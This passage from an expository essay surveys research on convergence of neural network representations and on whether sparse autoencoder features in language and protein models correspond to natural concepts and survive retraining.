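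Rotating a representation changes neither measure. The original zoo program and its rotated version would score 1 on both, although their features sort the animals differently. So two networks with a high score represent the same inputs as similar, but may have no individual feature in common.

### The evidence and its proposed causes

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and training task. The models that did well on a range of new visual tasks had similar representations, while those of the weaker models varied more.

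Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, giving the vision models the pictures and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest overlap was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

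Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. The zoo program could no longer merge the dolphin with the trout once it also had to predict milk. The second is network size. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Large networks could compute the same answers in very different ways, but training tends to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow with network size.

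These causes would connect the representation to the world in different ways. Training on more tasks forces a network to represent more of the distinctions that matter for those tasks. A bias towards simplicity comes from the network itself, and leads it to the world's own divisions only if those are simple too. Huh and colleagues think they may be, since scientists often describe the fundamental laws of nature as simple.

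They also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each sensor gives every event its own distinct observation. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it learns this perfectly, the inner product of its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

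where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. For example, if thunder accompanies lightning twenty times as often as it would by chance, the value is about 3. Recording the events as pictures or as sentences changes none of these probabilities, so a vision network and a language network would have the same table of inner products.

Real sensors can record different events identically. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs, and a photograph can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When they used more detailed captions, the representations of vision and language models were more similar, as we would expect if missing information had been reducing the similarity.

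*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but argues that the Platonic reading is unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that the supposed endpoint is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. This objection weakens the comparison with Plato more than it weakens the proof, since networks could still converge on representations that encode the same statistics.

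### Correcting for size

Larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, for a fixed number of items, the CKA of unrelated representations rises with their number of dimensions. The number of dimensions hardly affects neighbour overlap, whose chance level depends only on the number of neighbours compared (k) and the number of items (n). Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score will be higher by chance alone.

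To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and found the highest score over all layers each time. They set a threshold c that shuffled data would exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s to

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or to zero if s was below c. A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures and captions as the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They also found that the models placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

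They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on the same local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic claim because networks with all the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but networks with the same nearest neighbours can still arrange everything else differently, as in the example of the six animals.

### How fine is the agreement?

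In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items. When they compared each item's 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10), the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or less than one match per hundred neighbours. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap remained stable.

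Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. In their illustration, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car is another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. They compare this difference to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species has its own *Umwelt*, the world as that species perceives it. They also found that agreement with vision models stopped rising for recent, stronger language models.

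Overlap falls partly because the scale changes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. When they enlarged a collection of pictures and captions from 256 to 16,384 items, the median overlap of vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But the overlap between language models of the same design, trained from different seeds, hardly changed. This supports Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because two networks with the same fine structure would still agree at the finer scale.

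### Relations, distances and the calibration dispute

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences by using a global measure that ignores exact distances.

They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all items with the smallest total length, and measured the share of links that two models have in common. For the six animals, each tree has five links. Both trees link the trout to the salmon, the sparrow to the bat and the horse to the zebra, but their other two links differ, so the overlap is 3/5. Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

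They then required the distances to agree as well. If the two models give a shared link the lengths d_A and d_B, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, the link counts as

exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. A 10% difference in length counts as 0.91 of a match when τ = 1, 0.39 when τ = 0.1 and almost nothing when τ = 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
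|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights lower the score of any two models that disagree about distances, so the drop in scores is unsurprising. But scores also rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, even at the global scale, but much less on the distances between them.

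In October 2026, Shi and colleagues questioned the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap partly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. For the six animals, all three shared links join an animal to its nearest neighbour. In the real models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not show that this number rose with model size.

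They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' calibration can itself remove a global trend. The layer with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, and it may not be the layer with the highest real agreement. In an invented example, a small model has a best score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, which gives a calibrated score of 0.375. A larger model has a best score of 0.6, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.5, so its calibrated score is 0.2 and agreement appears to fall with size. If the larger model's best layer had a threshold of 0.2 when calibrated alone, its score would be 0.5 and agreement would still appear to rise with size.

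Shi and colleagues found that the effect of calibration varied between families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

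This does not restore the original claim, because the uncalibrated scores are still inflated. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends also rest on only three model sizes each. Preprocessing can matter as much as calibration, and it can affect even the rise in neighbour overlap, which survived calibration. For the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the trends after correction for chance were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap when the researchers first clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

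### From convergence to realism

Two populations of Barrett's Wookiees would develop the same three partitions only once in 840 attempts. If populations kept developing the same ones, we could no longer treat their partitions as accidents. Agreement between networks is the same kind of evidence, but it could have a common cause other than the structure of the world. For example, a hundred networks trained to recognise elements whose English names begin with "b" might all represent barium and boron as similar only because we gave them the same task.

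*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the Platonic hypothesis: a modest one, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and a realist one, that they increasingly recover the structure of reality itself. The paper argues that the realist reading needs a criterion for what a representation is about, because some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about what models are supposed to converge to, and that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as the models.

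*Structural realism* is one version of the realist reading. Culcu's *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the view that structures exist independently in nature and science discovers them. The rival view, structural idealism, holds that people impose structures on experience to organise and predict it. Structural realists can explain why Fresnel's equations survived after physicists abandoned the ether, since he was right about the relations between things even though he was wrong about what the things were. They could likewise say that networks discover which things resemble one another, even if the networks' internal numbers have no further meaning. If networks agreed on which things are neighbours but not on the exact distances between them, that would fit this view, provided the shared neighbours reflect relations in the world.

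Culcu argues that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge. But how strongly convergence supports the claim that networks discover real patterns also depends on how probable convergence would be if they did not, and several results suggest that this probability may be high.

Human descriptions are one possible common cause of the agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained on pictures with captions agreed more with language models than other vision models did. Further training these models to sort pictures into fixed classes reduced the agreement. They also found that the similarities between colours in a language model roughly matched human colour perception. The model may have learned these similarities from its training text, which was written by people with human colour vision. Huh and colleagues obtained roughly the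 same similarities from photographs, so copying from text is a less complete explanation. But camera makers design colour photographs for human eyes, so the photographs may also reflect human colour perception.

The training method can also make networks agree. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on which inputs were neighbours or had a CKA close to 1, even with very large training sets. When they added the penalty and kept the same data source, runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples.

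Huh and colleagues mention another common cause, which is that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning. Networks might for this reason converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Freiesleben (2023) argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that if networks develop the same concepts as we do, people probably also arrived at theirs by solving difficult prediction problems, and not through the inborn sense of similarity that Quine described. On this reading, people and networks may agree because they had similar problems to solve, whereas a realist might take their agreement as evidence that both have found the same real divisions in the world.

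He allows that the agreement may be incomplete. Networks can often reuse what they learned on one task for another, which suggests that they have learned some human concepts. But deliberately altered inputs cause them to make mistakes that people would not, and he thinks they probably learn non-human concepts as well.

Freiesleben's argument concerns where human concepts come from, and it leaves open whether those concepts follow real divisions. A concept formed for prediction can follow a real division if the task depends on it. But his reading weakens the argument from agreement to realism. Two species with the same predators and escape routes might both group leopards with human hunters, as O'Connor's vervets do, and their agreement would be better evidence about how they escape than about zoological kinds.

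### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Most of these studies compared existing models, trained largely on pictures and text that people had made or selected. To find out why networks agree, researchers would need to vary one possible cause at a time.

| What to vary | How to vary it | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Train some networks to sort animal photographs by habitat and others to sort the same photographs by ancestry | Networks agree only with those that had the same labels |
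| Human selection of data | Replace chosen photographs and captions with recordings from automatic cameras and microphones | Agreement with models of human text largely disappears |
| The learner | Change the architecture or the penalty on large weights, but keep the data and task | Agreement disappears between different kinds of learner |
| The task | Have networks predict things that people and animals rarely need to predict | Networks agree with one another but no longer with people |
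| The world | Change the laws of a simulated world, but keep the learners and the form of the task | Networks change their representations in the same way |

Huh and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which vision models trained without labels aligned closely with models trained with labels. Labels are therefore unlikely to explain all the agreement, although human choices may still have influenced it, because people chose the photographs.

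The task comparison is the most direct test of Freiesleben's reading. If networks still developed human concepts when their tasks had little in common with human tasks, shared tasks would be a poor explanation for those concepts. If the concepts disappeared, that would support his account of where they come from, but a promiscuous realist could still say that the new tasks required different real kinds.

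Changing a simulated world is the most direct test of whether its structure causes the agreement. In the four-state worlds, for example, we could replace the fixed cycle with random jumps between odd and even states, and give the networks too little capacity to represent all four states. If networks of many designs then grouped the states into odd and even, the new law would be the best explanation. But the experiment would have to reward predicting the next state in both worlds, because changing the reward could by itself produce a new grouping.

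## Why are sparse features taken for natural concepts?

Agreement between whole representations does not show which individual features, if any, correspond to real divisions in the world. To test whether a particular feature does, we first have to pick it out. Many researchers do this with sparse autoencoders, and the features they find often look like ordinary concepts, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

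### Why single neurons make poor features

The obvious candidates are *neurons*, the individual numbers that a layer of a network computes. Some are easy to interpret, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in a vision model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

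One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

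Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so one active feature makes others look slightly active. This does little harm if few features are active at once, because the network can filter out small values. Large networks also have room for more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

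Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model splits its probability among three words in the other situations, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that is on for both A and B, however little they have in common.

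### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of neurons. It turns the model's activity x into a long list of feature activities and tries to rebuild x from them. Its *encoder* computes the activity of each feature i as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. Its *decoder* then adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their activity:

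x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most features to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activities for each input.

Suppose the zoo program has only two numbers to represent three concepts, swimming, flying and burrowing. It could give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose also that the sparse autoencoder uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, and that all its constants are zero. The table gives each activity before and after the encoder replaces negative values with zero.

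| Animal | Program's activity | Swims | Flies | Burrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Sparrow | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 → 0 | 1 | −0.5 → 0 |
| Mole | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 1 |
| Duck | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 → 0 |

The program's first number is the same for the sparrow and the mole, so someone who looked only at that neuron might think they belonged together. The sparse features separate them, and the decoder rebuilds the first three animals exactly. For the duck, which both swims and flies, it gets the direction right but only half the length, a squared error of 0.25. An animal that did all three things would have an activity of (0, 0), the same as an animal that did none. The method works here only because animals rarely fit more than one of the three concepts.

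Real sparse autoencoders are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

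### Descriptions, units or concepts

Researchers who use sparse features differ widely in how much they claim about them. The most modest claim is that they are a useful way to describe a network's activity. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and did not take a position. Williams and colleagues would accept a convenient description, as long as it helps researchers explain and change what the model does.

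A stronger claim is that sparse features are the model's own units. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", in which every feature would have its own neuron. If so, there is a fact about which features a network has, and the features a sparse autoencoder finds can be right or wrong. Bricken and colleagues likewise conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles because both are unseen things that researchers have to posit and discover. But they do not commit to the view that sparse autoencoders are the way to find features.

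The strongest claim is that features are concepts that exist independently of any particular model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that features seem to be "fundamental abstractions for reasoning about the data", and that "cat" and "car" are features in a way that "cat plus car" is not. They did not require features to be understandable to people, since a protein-folding network might discover a chemical structure nobody had thought of. They preferred to define a feature as a property of the input that any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. This is close to the inquirer test, with networks as the inquirers.

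Bricken and colleagues found similar features in two networks trained from different seeds, and suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models". However, both networks had learned from the same text, so the features might exist only in the text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that training data inherit structure from the world, and that networks generalise to the extent that they learn this structure. But text also inherits structure from its authors and from the software that stores it, and learning that structure helps a network too.

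The laboratories' later work has concentrated on what features do inside models. Templeton and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 version that they still lack rigorous ways to check whether their features "faithfully capture model computations". *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jack Lindsey and others used closely related methods in 2025 to trace how a language model plans a rhyme. It also reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, after simpler methods did better in two large evaluations.

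### One idea in many forms

Bricken and colleagues studied one sparse feature for Arabic script in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The Arabic share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. The feature was inactive on some Arabic text, including several cases of the prefix "al-", but another Arabic feature was active there.

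Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and forcing it to a high value made the model more likely to produce Arabic script. The sparse autoencoder had access only to the activity of one layer, not to what the model later did with that activity, so these effects are separate evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model.

Many of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet were more abstract than one for Arabic script, which is easy to recognise from its characters. Some responded to the same concept in several languages. One was active both for computer code with security flaws and for general discussion of such flaws. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the sparse autoencoder only on text. A picture or a Japanese sentence shares no letters with an English sentence,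 so these features cannot depend on spelling alone. Checking whether a feature responds to such different inputs is a form of the induction test, and a feature that depended on surface details would probably have failed it.

But a concept can survive translation without being a natural kind. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a single object. They also found a feature for transport infrastructure, which was active for trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. People use all of these, or imagine using them, to get from one place to another. Speakers of every language share this interest, so the concept would survive translation whether or not it followed a division in nature.

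Steering, in which researchers change a feature's activity to change the model's output, has the same limit. Anthropic used the bridge feature to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into all its answers, which is good evidence that the feature affects the model. But researchers could also steer a model with a feature for elements whose English names begin with "b", and those elements are not a natural kind.

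### Features in models of proteins

Biology offers a stricter test, because biologists identify many categories by experiment, without looking at any network. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Some parts bind other molecules, and some speed up chemical reactions. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, much as other language models learn from text.

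Protein models learn some real structure without labels. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up next to each other once the protein folds. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect such neighbours, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Up to 51% of attention goes to functional binding sites, compared with a background rate of 4.8%. The review cautions that these correlations do not prove that the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

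Individual neurons in protein models also mix several concepts. *InterPLM* (2024) therefore applies sparse autoencoders to the protein model ESM-2. Some of the resulting features match categories biologists had already annotated. Others seem coherent but match no existing annotation, and the paper suggests that some of these may be new protein motifs, short patterns that carry out a function. It also proposes using the features to fill in missing annotations in protein databases. Peng and colleagues consider this work and similar research on the genome model Evo 2 promising.

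The significance of such a match depends on how researchers decide that a feature matches a category. Suppose a database marks 160 positions in a set of proteins as binding sites, and a feature is active at 100 positions, including 80 of the marked ones. Then 80% of the positions where the feature is active are known binding sites, and the feature finds half of all the known sites. The other 20 positions could be mistakes or unrecorded binding sites, and only an experiment can tell us which.

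Some features will also match categories by chance, because ten thousand features and a few hundred categories make millions of pairs. Researchers can estimate how many of the matches are accidental by applying the same criterion to neurons and to sparse features from a network with random weights.

The databases are also far from complete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one important collection contained only about 350 motifs in 2025, because finding them by experiment is slow. A feature that matches no known motif may still correspond to a real division. Models trained to reproduce the known motifs tend to miss those the collection lacks, which is a good reason to look for features without using labels.

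*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a more specific case, a protein model trained to predict the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) lose their shape. Some of the sparse features associated with high temperatures were active at places already known to matter for stability, including disulfide bonds, which hold parts of the chain together. Others were active at amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability.

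The association with temperature is weak evidence of a natural category, because the model was trained to predict temperature. The match with disulfide bonds is stronger evidence, because chemists can explain how these bonds stabilise a protein. The new amino acids remain candidates until someone changes them in the laboratory and measures the effect.

Proteins are a favourable case for the realist because natural selection gives the patterns in their sequences a cause. If a mutation destroys an important binding site, the organism may leave no descendants, so working sites are more common in the data. But related proteins also resemble one another in ways unrelated to the site, so a feature that seems to detect binding sites might instead detect one family of proteins. Researchers could check this by testing the feature on unrelated proteins that evolved the same kind of site.

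### Sparsity is an assumption about the world

Sparse autoencoders find features that are rarely active because their training rewards sparsity. Bricken and colleagues defend this choice by citing an old hypothesis that many of the natural variables behind our observations are sparse. Most texts, for example, have nothing to do with bridges or disulfide bonds.

Some important variables are not sparse. Every gas has a temperature, and every animal has a weight, which helps to predict how much it eats. A feature for weight would be active for every animal and incur the penalty every time. The temperature of a gas was also one of the best examples of a natural latent, so a concept can be natural in that sense without being sparse.

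The penalty can also favour one feature for a combination over separate features for its parts. Suppose λ = 0.1 and an improved encoder gives the duck an activity of 1 for both swimming and flying. The decoder then rebuilds the duck exactly, and the penalty is 0.2. If the dictionary has room for another feature, it can instead include a direction for ducks, (0.5, 0.87). This also rebuilds the duck exactly, but with a single activity of 1, so the penalty falls to 0.1. The "swims" feature would then be active for the trout but not for the duck.

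Ducks are a better natural kind than swimmers, but the dictionary includes a duck feature only because swimming and flying occur together often enough in the data. If most of the zoo's flying animals happened to have blue labels on their cages, the dictionary could include a feature for "flies and has a blue label" for the same reason. The preference for sparsity can help identify the true variables if they are sparse, but we can't tell from the size of the penalty whether they are.

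### Who writes the labels

A sparse autoencoder produces numbers that someone has to interpret. Because there can be millions of features, researchers usually leave this to a language model. Peng and colleagues describe the basic method, in which the model receives texts on which a feature is highly active and others on which it is not, and generates a description of what the first group has in common. Researchers then test the description by having a language model mark which other texts contain the concept, and measuring how well its marks agree with the feature's activity.

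Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The scale ran from 0, if the proposed description was unrelated to the text, to 3, if it fitted exactly. Strong activations received high scores. But this method examines only texts on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active for barium, beryllium and boron, and someone labels it "chemical elements". Every activation fits the label and would score 3. We discover the mistake only when we notice that the feature is inactive for iron and oxygen.

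Labels are also biased towards familiar ideas, since people and language models can only suggest descriptions they can think of and put into words. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a code that represents any kind of data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. One mainly responded to letters and another to digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. They eventually noticed that it responded to strings that decoded to ordinary text. A less persistent labeller might have called it another base64 feature or dismissed it as meaningless.

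Yet labellers cannot make sense of every feature. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result, many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for most of the others. If a feature is easy to label, that is therefore some evidence that training produced the structure behind it. It is weaker evidence that the feature corresponds to a natural kind, because many of the most familiar concepts are conventional. Both Anthropic teams also acknowledge that the features they describe in detail are unrepresentative, because they chose ones that were easy to analyse.

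### Finding concepts and using them

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better at finding unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. One evaluation they discuss used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. A classifier that used sparse features did no better than one that used the model's original activity, as expected, because a reconstruction loses some of the information in the original. In the other evaluation, which used 500 concepts, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching feature.

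In these tasks, the researcher supplies the concept. Sparse autoencoders have done better when the task is to find the concept. One team used one to study what makes people click on news headlines. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

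Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can test the concept without the feature. For example, they can mark the headlines that mention protests and check whether those headlines get more clicks. The test works even if the feature misses half of those headlines. A convenient description is enough, and the evidence that the concept is worth keeping comes from the new test.

Peng and colleagues list a mixed collection of concepts, including climate change, the Byzantine Empire, people named Katie or Kathryn, and things that end in "it". Nobody would take the last for a natural kind, although representing it would help a model write rhymes.

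### Does a feature's past matter?

Most studies examine a network only after training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) argues that two features that look alike after training can still be different kinds of thing if only one has been stable since early in training. Biologists make a similar distinction when they classify animals by ancestry instead of appearance.

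The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the training of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted features from neighbouring points as the same feature if those features were active on similar tokens. They arranged the features in a hierarchy, placing a broad feature above narrower ones if it was active on most of their tokens. About fifty features in each model persisted through most of training, and most of these (73% and 59%) were already present after the first 1% of training. The researchers then removed similarly sized groups of features and measured how much the model's loss rose.

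| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Features at the same level of the hierarchy, with shorter histories | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Features at the bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Removing the long-lived features did the most damage in both models, but in the smaller model the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90). In the larger model, removing features from the bottom of the hierarchy did more damage than removing the short-lived features above them. The evidence that a feature's history matters, which comes mainly from the larger model, is therefore clearer than the evidence that its place in the hierarchy matters.

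A feature that lasts through much of training could be a better candidate for a real unit of the model, but its persistence does not show that it corresponds to anything in the world. About a third of the long-lived features were already weakly active before training began, when the weights were still random. Those that most affected the loss lacked recognisable meanings and mainly marked boundaries between bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

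## Do sparse features survive a change of seed, dictionary or model?

A feature that lasts through most of a model's training can still disappear when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder. If the model has units of its own, a second attempt on the same model should find them too. Researchers have repeated the search with new seeds, larger dictionaries, other texts and other models.

### The same model with a new seed

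In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both received the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction (when a feature is active) and once by decoder direction (what it adds to the reconstruction), each time maximizing total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

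Only 42% of the features met this standard. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the share was 30%. Adding seeds only slowly raised the share of features with a counterpart. With nine sparse autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text such as disclaimers and licensing terms. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

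*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

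We can compare 75% with 42% and 30% because the average reappearance rate is also the share of features we should expect to match in one other run. Part of the difference comes from the matching rule, because Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree. Both teams found that limiting each feature to one partner makes little difference. Dictionary size probably contributes too, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries, and theirs were two and eight times as large as those for GPT-2.

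The two teams also studied different models and different parts of them, and their papers do not show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Training length cannot explain it. Both teams found that longer training increases agreement, but Gerasimov and colleagues used about an eighth as much text as Paulo and Belrose used for Pythia. Even with ten times more text than in their main experiment, about 8% of the GPT-2 features remained unstable.

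A sparse autoencoder can perform well long before its features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did. But for one kind of sparse autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference dictionary, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. As with the predictive models in earlier sections, good performance did not determine the internal variables.

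The stable features in GPT-2 also mattered more to its predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on what remained. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the next-word predictions much more.

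The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

### Do matching features have matching effects?

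Two features can add the same direction to a reconstruction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes a feature and, separately, its match from another seed. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that represent images. If the first removal changes the network's output by δ and the second changes it by δ′, the error is

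Σ |δ′ − δ|² / Σ |δ|², summed over a set of images.

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, if the second change is in the same direction as the first but half its size, the error is exactly 0.25.

| Network, layer and dictionary size | All pairs that passed | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 41% | 79% |
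| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 70% | 89% |

No pair passed the test when Li shuffled the matches or when the second sparse autoencoder kept random decoder directions, so matching identifies something real about what the features do. But in DINOv2's sixth layer, two-fifths of the pairs that met the usual standard for a match failed the test.

We can see why from a second formula in the paper, which measures how much two features differ in what they add to the layer itself:

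1 + r² − 2rcρ.

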